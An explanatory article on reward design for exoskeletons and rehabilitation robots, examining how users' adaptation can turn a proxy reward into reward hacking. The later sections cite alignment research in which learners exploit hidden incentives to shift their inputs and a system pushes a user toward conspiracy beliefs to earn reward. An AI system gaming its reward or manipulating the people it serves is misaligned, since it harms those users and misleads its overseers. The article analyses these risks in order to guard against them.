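# Co-adaptation between people and physically assistive robots as a moving reward target

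## What is a physically assistive robot rewarded for?

A physically assistive robot exerts force on a person, or on an object the person is handling, to help with a movement or task. Most of the research concerns three kinds. An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn on the body, with motors that push on the hip, knee or ankle in time with the wearer's stride. A rehabilitation robot guides the arm or leg of a patient, often someone recovering from a stroke, through movements the patient is trying to relearn. A collaborative robot arm works beside a person in a factory and carries part of a load, holds a workpiece steady or hands over a component.

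Each of these machines has a controller, the software that sets how hard the motors push from moment to moment. Engineers tune or train the controller to maximize a number, called a reward, or to minimize its negative, called a cost. No sensor can directly measure whether a person walks more easily or whether a worker's back will hold out until retirement. So engineers build the number from proxies, which are quantities that sensors can measure and that are expected to correlate with the outcome people want.

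### What the instruments read

The easiest quantities to measure are the robot's own, such as the torque and power at its joints. Torque is turning force about a joint, in newton-metres. Joint power is torque multiplied by angular velocity, so a motor that applies 40 newton-metres while the ankle turns at 3 radians per second delivers 120 watts. Power is positive when the motor pushes the way the joint is already moving and negative when it resists that movement. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024) fitted an ankle exoskeleton with a rotary encoder for the joint angle and a strain gauge for the torque, which are enough to compute power continuously.

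Mechanical power measures the motor's output but not the wearer's response, and the wearer may relax into the push, brace against it or waste it. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, warn that positive mechanical power may correlate with the user's energy cost, but that maximising this power does not minimise that cost. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*, note that several exoskeleton rewards favour positive power at the hip, and that the same approach may fail at the knee, which mostly absorbs power during walking and running.

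Metabolic cost, the rate at which the body uses energy, is the most common objective for walking exoskeletons, according to Díaz, De Bock and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of wearable device parameters using an EMG-based objective function*. The wearer breathes into a mask, and an instrument records the oxygen taken up and the carbon dioxide given off. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) converts the two flows into watts per kilogram with a standard type of formula:

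$$\text{metabolic rate} = \frac{0.278\,A + 0.075\,B}{m}$$

Here $A$ is the oxygen taken up and $B$ the carbon dioxide given off, both in millilitres per minute, and $m$ is body mass in kilograms. For a 70 kg walker who takes up 1,000 ml of oxygen a minute and gives off 850 ml of carbon dioxide, the formula gives about 4.9 W/kg. Researchers subtract the rate for quiet standing, say 1.2 W/kg, which leaves 3.7 W/kg as the net metabolic rate of walking. Digestion also raises the reading, so the participants in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* ate nothing for at least three hours before testing.

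Measuring a walker's energy use from their breath is slow, and *Body-In-The-Loop* (Felt, Selinger and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A walker supplies perhaps 20 noisy breaths a minute, and the gas at the mouth lags behind the muscles with a time constant of about 42 seconds. After a sudden change of effort, the reading therefore takes more than two minutes to move 95% of the way to its new level. Researchers usually wait three minutes and then average the readings over the next three. At that pace, testing five settings of one parameter takes half an hour, and testing every combination of five settings for two parameters takes two and a half hours. In *Mapping the Multidimensional Link Between Spatiotemporal Gait Features and Metabolic Cost*, older adults walked for eight to ten minutes to produce one steady value.

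The wait yields a single figure for the whole body's energy use. Felt and colleagues defend it as a catch-all, since a wearer in discomfort will probably fight the device and burn more energy doing so. That argument seems right for plainly bad settings but is less convincing for the rest. In their survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single physiological measure fully captures fatigue, balance and comfort. Total energy use can also fall while the load on one joint rises.

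Electromyography (EMG) measures the activity of individual muscles more directly, using electrodes on the skin to detect the electrical activity that accompanies a contraction. Díaz and colleagues placed four electrodes on each leg, over the front of the thigh, two parts of the calf and the shin. They filtered each signal, made all of it positive, smoothed it into an envelope and divided it by the highest peak for that muscle, because raw voltages can't be compared across muscles or people. Other researchers divide by the signal recorded during a maximal effort. In *Effects of an active exoskeleton on the muscle activity*, a lifting experiment, subjects lay face down and strained against a fixed resistance for three seconds, then repeated the effort after a minute's rest. The researchers used the higher of the two values. *The Impact of Normalization Procedures on Surface Electromyography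 (sEMG) Data Integrity* lists motivation, pain and learning among the factors that can make this maximum unreliable. If a subject holds back during calibration, the recorded maximum is too low, and their muscles will seem to work harder in later measurements.

An EMG signal is immediate, but a stable average takes time. Díaz and colleagues gave each setting three minutes and set aside the first for the walker to settle. Skin electrodes also miss deep muscles and pick up signals from neighbouring ones, according to *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists*. *FleXo*, a study of a back-support exoskeleton, notes that ligaments, discs and connective tissue also contribute to compression of the spine, so lower activity in a back muscle does not alone prove that the spine is less loaded. Designers also have to choose which muscles to include in the reward.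 The reward in *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises activation only in hip-related muscles, so the penalty would not change if the calf took on extra work.

Tracking error is the gap between the planned movement and the actual one, usually measured in joint angles or in hand or foot position. Encoders, motion sensors or cameras supply it many times a second. Choi and colleagues turn it into a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying the squared error by a negative constant and taking the exponential. With a constant of −2.0, a summed squared error of 0.1 scores 0.82; with the more lenient −0.4, it scores 0.96. Their reference movement came from one healthy person on a treadmill, so a high score means walking like that person. A larger limitation is that tracking error can be exactly the same whether the patient moved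 the limb along the path or the robot dragged it.

Factories use ergonomic scores such as RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment), worksheets that turn joint angles, loads and repetition into a whole number for postural risk. *DULA and DEBA* (Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues, 2022) gives the range as 1 to 7 for RULA and 1 to 15 for REBA, with higher numbers meaning greater risk. An ergonomist usually scores only the worst posture in a task, on site or from video, but a robot with a body-tracking system can score posture at every moment.

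The whole-number scores are hard for a machine to optimise, however. A worker can shift an elbow several degrees without changing the score, then one more degree makes it jump, so an optimiser has no slope to follow between jumps. Human raters also tend to disagree when a limb sits at such a border, according to *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review*. Yazdani and colleagues smoothed the steps by training neural networks on six million computer-generated postures for each worksheet, and the networks agreed with the original worksheets more than 98% of the time. That agreement doesn't show that the worksheets predict injury, and the literature is divided on their validity. Yazdani and colleagues regard RULA and REBA as scientifically validated, while *Comparing risk assessment methods for work-related musculoskeletal disorders* describes ergonomic methods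 in general as still having many limitations, especially in their validity.

### From several measures to one number

A controller needs a single figure to improve, so designers add the measures up. The usual form is

$$R = -\sum_i w_i c_i$$

where each $c_i$ is a cost, such as metabolic rate or tracking error, and each $w_i$ is a weight that says how much the designer minds it. Take two exoskeleton settings. Setting A gives a net metabolic cost of 2.8 W/kg and a tracking error of 6 degrees; setting B gives 3.2 W/kg and 3 degrees. With weights of 1 and 0.1, A scores −3.4 and B scores −3.5, so the controller prefers A. Raise the second weight to 0.2 and the scores become −4.0 and −3.8, and it prefers B. The wearer has done nothing different.

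Rewards used in practice have many terms. Choi and colleagues add five tracking terms and subtract three penalties, for metabolic effort, jerky muscle signals and excessive motor torque. They first train a simulated person without assistance, then add the exoskeleton, multiply the metabolic weight by ten and loosen most of the tracking terms, because assistance changes how a person moves. They found all the weights by trial and error, which is normal practice, so the balance between effort and form depends on which weights happened to work.

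*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) makes a rare controlled comparison of two controllers whose rewards differ only in the weight on the power term, which is 0.005 in one and zero in the other. The version without the power term went onto the hardware. The second controller started from the finished first one, so the two are not independent trials. A weight can also be too large. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied the penalty on effort for simulated people doing a reaction task, with no robot involved. Large penalties tended to lower the success rate, presumably because doing little saves effort.

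Some designers change the formula so that one gain cannot buy off another loss. Lakmazaheri and colleagues wanted older adults to walk both faster and more economically, and used

$$\text{cost} = \left(\frac{c_{time}}{c^0_{time}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{c_{energy}}{c^0_{energy}}\right)^2$$

Here $c_{time}$ is the time taken to cover a unit of distance, $c_{energy}$ is the net metabolic rate, and the zeros mark the same person's values in ordinary shoes. Ordinary walking scores 2. A setting that saves 10% of the energy but adds 10% to the time scores 0.81 + 1.21, or 2.02, which is slightly worse than no help at all. Without the squares, the two changes would cancel out. An earlier experiment gave reason to worry about this trade-off. It tuned an exoskeleton for speed alone, and the energy used for walking ended up anywhere from 31% below normal to 78% above it. *Postural Virtual Fixtures for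 Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) goes further and multiplies its joint scores, each between 0 and 1, so one low score keeps the product low however high the others are.

These proxies may still be poor measures of the real aim. Slade and colleagues describe a common misstep, which is to optimise something easy to measure that later turns out to correlate poorly with that aim. AI researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that a system scores highly without achieving what the reward was written to achieve.

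### The loop, and the person inside it

Human-in-the-loop optimisation tunes a device while a person uses it, repeating four steps. The experiment by Lakmazaheri and colleagues illustrates these steps.

1. The robot acts. The exoskeleton applies a torque pattern once per step, defined by four numbers: the size of the peak, its timing, and how quickly the torque rises and falls.
2. The person responds, here by walking for two minutes at whatever speed feels comfortable.
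3. The instruments measure the response. The treadmill gives the speed and the mask gives the metabolic rate.
4. An algorithm updates the controller. It compares the costs of the patterns tried so far and proposes new ones.

The ten participants, all over 65, each tried 96 assistance patterns during 192 minutes of walking over several days. In a separate test afterwards, they walked 8% faster and used energy at a 19% lower rate with the tuned assistance than in the zero-torque condition, in which they wore the exoskeleton but it neither helped nor resisted.

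The four steps are harder than ordinary engineering because the person being measured keeps changing. According to Slade and colleagues, people first respond to a new device within seconds using their existing control, then adjust that control over hours, and there are signs that their muscles remodel over days. Healthy young adults need roughly three hours of practice to adapt fully to an ankle exoskeleton, according to figures cited by Lakmazaheri and colleagues. A single measurement takes two to six minutes, so dozens can fall within one stretch of learning, each taken on a slightly more practised walker than the last.

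In the earlier example with the original weights, the controller might test setting A first and B an hour later. By then the wearer has learned to use the device and expends 3.0 W/kg with B, where a novice would have expended 3.2. B's score rises from −3.5 to −3.3 and beats A's. The algorithm attributes this improvement to the setting, although it came from the wearer's learning. Lakmazaheri and colleagues anticipated this problem and included the same generic torque pattern in every block of the tuning sessions, twelve times in total. Because the assistance in that pattern was fixed, a steady drift in its readings has to come mainly from the person, through learning or tiredness.

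### Less effort, more effort, fewer injuries

Suppose the EMG signal from a muscle falls by a fifth once the robot starts to help. For a healthy hiker in an exoskeleton, this is the intended result. In a stroke patient, it may mean the patient has stopped trying. For an assembly worker, it could be good or bad, depending on what the rest of the body is doing.

An exoskeleton for healthy users is meant to reduce effort, so its reward penalizes metabolic cost and muscle activity. A therapy robot is meant to help patients regain the ability to move without it, and the work they do while practising is part of the treatment. Felt and colleagues list a "desired user training effort" among the things a device might be tuned to enforce, along with energy saving and comfort. For a device tuned this way, a falling metabolic cost can be a warning that the patient is doing less of the work. *Cardiopulmonary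 exercise testing early after stroke using feedback-controlled robotics-assisted treadmill exercise* measures the patient's contribution separately. It attributes the rise in oxygen uptake from rest to passive walking to being moved by the machine, and the further rise from passive to active walking to the patient's own effort. A controller rewarded only for low energy use would push the patient's contribution towards zero. Assist-as-needed control partly addresses this problem. In the early form described by *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement*, it supplies torque only when the patient strays far from the intended movement.

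A workplace robot is meant to prevent injury, but back and shoulder injuries can take years to build up, which is too long for a controller to use them as its reward. Slade and colleagues list injury risk, joint loading and pain among the outcomes that are hard to measure directly while a device is running, and say that better metrics will first require basic research. In the meantime, the worker's current posture score is used as a proxy for the long-term health of their spine. Research that *FleXo* draws on treats both peak and accumulated torque on the lower back as risk factors in manual handling. A robot could improve every posture and still leave the accumulated load unchanged if the easier work led the worker to lift more boxes in a shift.

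## When does a change in the user turn the reward into reward hacking?

A wearer's muscle activity can fall because the robot has better settings or because the wearer has changed, and a reward for low muscle activity rises either way. To separate the two causes, let $\theta$ be the robot's settings, such as the size and timing of a torque pulse, and let $h$ be the person's behaviour, including how hard each muscle works, how long the steps are, and how heavily the person leans on the device. The reward $J(\theta, h)$ depends on both. If the settings stay fixed for long enough, the person's behaviour moves towards a settled response, $h^*(\theta)$, that depends on the settings.

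People can settle into the gait that a device makes most economical. The review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* describes an experiment by Selinger, Donelan and colleagues in which a knee exoskeleton resisted the wearer in proportion to step frequency, which raised or lowered the most economical frequency. After enough experience, the wearers shifted to the new optimum, even where it saved them little energy.

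Now change the setting slightly and let the person settle again. By the chain rule, the reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh^*}{d\theta}$$

The direct effect, $\partial J/\partial\theta$, is how much the reward changes with the setting when the person's behaviour stays the same. The rest of the change is the adaptation term, which is the reward's sensitivity to the person's behaviour multiplied by the setting's influence on that behaviour. When this term is positive, the robot earns reward by changing the person's behaviour.

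*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) gives two conditions for a robot to influence someone: the robot's performance must depend on the person's actions, and the person must be willing to change those actions in response. These conditions match the two factors in the adaptation term, which is zero if either factor is zero. Neither factor is likely to be zero for a robot strapped to a person's leg.

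In an invented example, a robot supports a person's leg, and its reward falls by 1 for each degree of tracking error and by 0.5 for each percentage point of maximum muscle activity. One more newton-metre of help would cut the error by 0.1 degrees if the person kept working as before, so the direct effect is +0.1. But the person relaxes by 2 percentage points. Each point reduces the effort penalty by 0.5 and adds 0.2 degrees of error, a net gain of 0.3, so the adaptation term is +0.6. The reward rises by 0.7, six-sevenths of it because the person does less, even though the tracking error grows by 0.3 degrees.

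A hiker with a heavy pack wants to use less effort. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* had the same aim, and tuned its device to minimise energy use under loads of 15% and 30% of body weight. For a stroke patient, the same reduction in effort means lost practice, but everything the controller can measure is identical in the two cases.

The difference lies in what people want from the robot. Write $V(\theta, h)$ for that outcome, which no instrument reports directly. A change in the user feeds reward hacking when it raises the reward and lowers the outcome:

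$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{\partial V}{\partial h}\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} < 0$$

Both products are positive for the hiker, but the second is negative for the patient unless the help also lets her take so many more steps that she gets more practice overall. So this condition identifies a harmful influence on the user, but judging a setting still requires considering all of its effects on $V$.

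### Drift, teaching, compensation and dependence

Drift means that the best setting changes because the person changes. The hip controller in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* increased its wearers' hip range of motion by 36.8%. A torque pulse with fixed timing, tuned on the original, shorter leg swing, might well arrive at the wrong moment on the longer one. The tuning would then be out of date, but this would not be reward hacking.

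Teaching means that the person becomes more skilled. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit*, participants carrying 20.4 kg walked for 20 minutes per session in a powered suit that assisted the hip. Compared with walking in the unpowered suit, the powered suit reduced their net metabolic cost by 6.2% in the first session, 10.5% in the third and 10.3% in the fifth. Five months later, the reduction was still 10.1%. This is skill at using the device, whereas therapy aims at skill in the movement itself. *Joint coordination constraints using an upper limb exoskeleton impact novel skill acquisition* warns that robot modes that appear to help people with well-known tasks may not help novices learning a dynamic task.

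Compensation lowers the measured load by raising another. According to *Training and Familiarization with Industrial Exoskeletons*, a poor fit or a frame misaligned with the wearer's joints may increase the load on joints elsewhere in the body. A back-support frame could therefore reduce the measured activity of the back muscles while increasing the load on the knees. Compensation can also occur within one joint. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* cites several studies in which muscle activity at the assisted joint fell while the opposing muscles also contracted.

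Rewards based on only a few muscles can miss such shifts, and engineers still build them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to write and revise an elbow exoskeleton's control code to lower the mean activity of chosen muscles. Across three tasks, the single participant's biceps activity was 29.4% lower and triceps activity 35.2% lower than without an exoskeleton. Those figures don't measure shoulder or trunk activity. The models also received the participant's reports of discomfort, which might reveal a large shift of load.

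Dependence means that the person performs worse without the robot than if they had never had its help. For example, a robot might complete every reach for a stroke patient. After six weeks she can reach 30 cm on her own, but ordinary practice would have brought her to 35 cm. If she started at 20 cm, her own record would show improvement, and only a comparison with similar patients who had no robot would reveal the loss. One plausible cause of dependence is slacking, the motor system's tendency to reduce its effort when a robot keeps the movement accurate.

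One person can show several of these changes at once, and the reward adds their effects together. A warehouse worker may learn to use a lifting aid, move some of the load to the knees and lose a little back strength, all in the same month.

### Which person does the reward describe?

Engineers also choose when to measure the person, usually through the test schedule, and the timing determines which changes in the person can affect the reward.

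The simplest choice is to evaluate the robot with novices, using the reward $J(\theta, h_0)$, where $h_0$ is behaviour on first contact. Novices are easy to recruit, and the robot hasn't yet changed their behaviour. But a setting that feels awkward on the first day and works best in the second week will lose to one that works better at first. If the exosuit researchers had stopped after one session, they would have missed about two-fifths of the saving they found in the third. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* reports similar doubts about whether short laboratory studies represent long-term exoskeleton use in the field.

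Human-in-the-loop optimisation normally scores a setting with the person as currently adapted, $J(\theta, h_t)$. That score is accurate for today, but a setting can score well because of what the person learned under earlier ones, as in the example of settings A and B in the previous section.

Measuring the fully adapted person, $J(\theta, h^*(\theta))$, removes most of that confusion but takes a lot of participants' time. The load-carrying experiment had three participants, each with more than 70 hours of experience in optimisation studies with that type of exoskeleton. The result describes experts and leaves out the time and effort needed to become one. The measured reward also includes the whole adaptation term, so a therapy robot scored this way gets full credit for a patient who has adapted by letting it do the work.

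The remaining option is to switch the assistance off and compute $J(0, h_t)$. This is the natural test for therapy, and it can reveal dependence on the robot. For a load-carrying exoskeleton, it leaves out the help the wearer bought the device for. A single poor result is also ambiguous because the person may be tired, need time to readjust, or have done no better before using the robot.

### Predictions and recommendations that change people

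The same derivative appears in machine learning. For example, a bank predicts that a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and distinguish two kinds of solution. A model is stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining would return the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data it produces. In the notation above, the direct effect is zero at a smooth stable point once the person has settled, while the total derivative, including the adaptation term, is zero at a smooth optimal point.

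One example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one value of the input feature, the forecast chance of heads is $0.5 + \theta$ and the true chance is $0.5 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the forecast moves the coin. The stable forecaster has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable forecaster gives heads a 75% chance, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster gives heads an 83% chance, and heads comes up 77% of the time. Its forecast is further from the true chance, but its squared error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

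An engineer who keeps finding the best settings for the wearer's current gait is looking for a stable point, not trying to change the wearer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point is the worst point available, by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these cases, retraining reliably converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the setting to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. A designer who ignores the wearer's response can likewise settle on poor settings and see no reason to change them.

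Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. That assumption fits a learning body badly, since the exosuit's benefit depended on how many sessions the wearer had completed. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) is closer, because it lets the data depend on earlier models and lets groups adapt at different speeds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and assumes nothing about how the data depend on the history of models. Both papers are mainly about stability, though, and a controller could be perfectly stable even if a patient can't walk without it.

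Whether an optimiser finds the adaptation term depends on how it learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. The paper does not treat such a shift as bad in itself, since a working collision alarm also causes one by making collisions rarer. An incentive to cause a shift is present if the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. In one test, an algorithm had to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad prediction of one would make the other easier to predict later. Algorithms trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When an outer loop periodically copied the best-scoring learners over the worst, the learners often did, although the performance measure had not changed.

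In the same way, exoskeleton tuning probably hides the incentive to cause slow changes in the wearer. Suppose a wearer completes 95% of the adaptation in three hours, at a rate proportional to the distance left. A three-minute trial then captures about 5% of a setting's eventual effect on the person, and the remaining 95% affects the scores of later settings. Fast responses, such as relaxing into a push within a few strides, happen within the three minutes, so the incentive to cause them was never hidden. A manufacturer that trained many controllers for weeks each and kept the highest scorers would expose the incentive to cause slow changes too. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender.

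Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider the harder problem where the person's standards change too. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but each later push earns 100 because he now approves, so the total reward is positive from the third step onwards. They compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which version of the person judges the outcome. The initial, current and final Bob correspond roughly to a robot's user as a novice, as adapted so far and as fully adapted. Another objective uses the person Bob would have become without the system, which is the comparison needed to detect dependence. All eight either permit unwanted influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Having the system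 plan less far ahead removes some of the incentive to influence people but not all of it, since clickbait earns its reward in a single step.

Physical measurements are easier to use as rewards in one respect, because a watt per kilogram means the same thing even as the wearer goes from novice to expert. Bob's problem returns once the reward includes comfort or preference, since a wearer may come to like a level of help simply from being used to it.

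Later work has broadened the question but not settled it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends it from single users to populations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as control over preferences that keep evolving, and concedes that the target is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements, which for an assistive robot means choosing $V$.

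### The cost of leaving adaptation out

If the adaptation term causes the problem, a designer could remove it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this. It calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The agent then maximises reward only through effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. If the delicate part is the robot's user, the robot maximises $J(\theta, \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is how the person would have behaved under some default policy, so it gets no reward for changing the person.

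In their toy example, an agent is hurrying to an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and an ordinary agent shoves them into the river. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person stays where they are. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short path. It responds to changes without trying to cause them, which is roughly what one would want from a robot whose user is learning.

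The method removes the incentive to make a patient passive, but it also removes the incentive to teach. If the reward is frozen on the exosuit wearer as they were in the first session, a suit that people can learn to use well has no advantage over one that they can't. The loss is worse in therapy, where the robot's purpose is to change the patient. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may be their influence on users.

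A path-specific objective also doesn't stop drift entirely. Farquhar and colleagues say their method gives safety only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. In their simulated recommender, the objective slowed the change in users' tastes, but even completely random recommendations caused some change. Gait looks unstable in this sense, because the walkers in the knee experiment changed their steps to suit a machine that was not optimizing for that change.

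Designers also have to find $\bar h$. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions. A patient can't spend the same month both with and without the robot. Designers would have to estimate the missing history from a simulation or other patients, and patients vary widely.

A compromise would block only some paths, so that the robot gains from the user's growing skill but not from the user's falling effort. That requires measuring skill and effort separately, which metabolic energy use can't do because it falls both when skill grows and when effort drops. Carroll and colleagues offer a more cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as no intervention. Applied to physical assistance, the rule would require a setting to leave the user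 no worse off with or without the robot. That seems a sensible minimum for therapy, but it would also reject a load-carrying exoskeleton that saved a hiker 10% of her energy and left her calves slightly weaker, a trade she might gladly accept.

### Has a real robot exploited a real user?

No published study appears to document an assistive robot raising its reward by exploiting a real user's adaptation in a way that leaves the user worse off. The nearest case, a milder one, is *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which tuned the hip and knee stiffness of an exoskeleton for six healthy people who had never worn a robot. The cost function combined the robot's effort, the walker's tracking error and the stiffness itself. Over two days, each person walked with 70 settings for a minute each. Scores improved significantly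 from the first day to the second under every controller, including the untuned baseline, and the tuned settings did no better than that baseline. Christou and colleagues suggest that the walkers may have been adapting for their own purposes, such as comfort or saving energy. The score changed as the walkers adapted, but nothing indicates that the optimiser improved it by making anyone worse off.

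The case for concern therefore rests on separate findings. Walkers settle into whatever gait takes little energy with the device, practice alters the score, and load can move to places that nobody measures. In simulation, exploitation is enough of a risk that designers guard against it. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* switched off the reward for tracking hip motion in one training stage so that the exoskeleton couldn't collect it by resisting the hip. No experiment on real users has yet shown a controller moving towards certain settings because the wearer's response raised the score, with the wearer ending up worse off.

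A small exploit would be hard to detect because a harmful change of a few percent could be dismissed as measurement error. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, tuning cut metabolic cost by at most 3.5% compared with a generic controller. The researchers dismissed the savings as not meaningful because the measurement error is 2 to 3%.

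## How do people change their gait when an exoskeleton helps them?

Practice can change a walker's energy use by far more than the 2 to 3% measurement error that might hide a small exploit. The best evidence is a Stanford University experiment in which fifteen young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton each walked for about nine hours in a pair of powered ankle exoskeletons. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) examined how much of the benefit comes from practice and how much from fitting the settings to the individual.

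Each exoskeleton was a 0.88 kg frame on a running shoe. Motors beside the treadmill, which ran at 1.25 metres per second, pulled on the frame through cables to help the foot push off. The only instructions were to walk comfortably and to "let the device do the work for you", which may have encouraged people to yield to the push rather than resist it.

On the first day, everyone completed two six-minute trials in each of three conditions: ordinary running shoes, zero torque, and a generic torque pattern. The generic pattern averaged the settings an optimiser had found for ten other people. It peaked just past the middle of the stride, at 0.54 newton-metres per kilogram of body mass, or about 38 newton-metres for a 70 kg walker. Five training days followed, each with 72 minutes of practice and then another round of tests.

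Poggensee and Collins randomly assigned five people to each of three kinds of practice. The static group used the generic pattern throughout. The continued-optimisation group tried different patterns for two minutes each, while an algorithm ranked them by energy cost and narrowed its search from one day to the next. The re-optimisation group did the same, but the algorithm restarted every day, so the patterns stayed varied to the end.

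On the first day, the generic pattern reduced net metabolic energy use by an average of 10% relative to zero torque. The standard deviation was 11 percentage points, and some people used more energy with the help than without it. By the end of training, the same pattern reduced energy use by 31% in the continued-optimisation group, and patterns tuned to each person reduced it by 39%. The generic pattern applied the same torque before and after training, so the larger reduction came from changes in the walkers.

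By these figures, about a quarter of the full benefit was present on first use, half came from practice and a quarter from customisation. These shares are rough, partly because the 10% is an average over all fifteen people, whereas the other two figures come from five of them. The tuned patterns were also stronger on average than the generic one, with a peak of 0.68 newton-metres per kilogram, and the best time for the peak varied between people by less than 2% of the stride, so a stronger generic pattern might have captured part of the benefit that Poggensee and Collins attribute to customisation.

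The baseline also changed, because people took about 27 minutes to get used to the unpowered exoskeleton. The first day's zero-torque reading may therefore have been too high, which would exaggerate the novices' 10% saving, so Poggensee and Collins consider their estimate of the training effect a lower bound.

### The learning curve

Everyone walked with the unchanging generic pattern at least 32 times over the six days, so the readings trace the person's learning. Poggensee and Collins fitted them with an exponential curve:

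$$\eta = a + a_0 e^{-\omega t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the metabolic cost and $t$ is the number of minutes the person has spent walking with assistance. The cost starts at $a + a_0$ and settles towards $a$, at a speed set by $\omega$. A person counted as an expert once the curve came within 5% of $a$. For the fifteen people together, that took 109 minutes. When the curve was refitted to resampled data, the middle half of the results fell between 91 and 131 minutes.

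Suppose, with invented values, that a walker's cost starts at 3.0 W/kg and settles at 2.3, and that $\omega$ is 0.0166 per minute. After 12 minutes, the total assisted walking people did on the first day, the cost is 2.87 and the walker has made 18% of the eventual improvement. After 25 minutes, the walker has made 34%. At 109 minutes the cost is 2.41, which is within 5% of the settled value, but a sixth of the improvement is still to come because the 5% is measured against the settled cost, not the drop. Making 95% of the improvement would take about three hours.

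Earlier estimates of how long people's energy use takes to level off ranged from 18 to 90 minutes. Poggensee and Collins suspect that many of those experiments stopped too soon. When few readings come from after energy use has leveled off, the fitted curve tends to underestimate how long learning takes.

The kind of practice also made a large difference:

| Practice | Variety of torque patterns | Time to expertise (model) | Final saving with the generic pattern |
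|---|---|---|---|
| Static | None | 218 minutes | 28% |
| Continued optimisation | Wide at first, then narrow | 131 minutes | 31% |
| Re-optimisation | Wide throughout | 81 minutes | 17.5% |

The re-optimisation group's energy use levelled off earliest, but at a worse value, so the short time does not show that they learned fastest. Some people who had improved in the first days slipped back to where they had started. The group's 17.5% reduction is also uncertain, because there were only five people, their results varied widely, and Poggensee and Collins report P = 0.09. They suggest that the group may have remained untrained, or that its members may have learned a different task, settling on one cautious gait that worked tolerably with every pattern the algorithm might try next.

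Either way, a reading that has stopped changing doesn't prove that the wearer has found a good way to use the device. In the previous section, the notation $h^*(\theta)$ implied that the settled response depends only on the robot's settings. Here groups settled at different levels of energy use under the same generic pattern, which suggests that the response also depends on how people practised. An engineer who scored the generic pattern once the re-optimisation group's readings had levelled off would have credited it with little more than half the saving that the other two groups got from it.

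The algorithm had not finished its search either. In the continued-optimisation group, the three timing values settled within two rounds of the search, each consisting of nine patterns and 18 minutes of walking, but the peak torque was still rising after all twenty rounds. Extending the fitted curve gives a final peak torque of 1.02 newton-metres per kilogram, reached after 106 rounds, or nearly 32 hours of walking. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates to five times the length of the data and the resampled fits varied widely.

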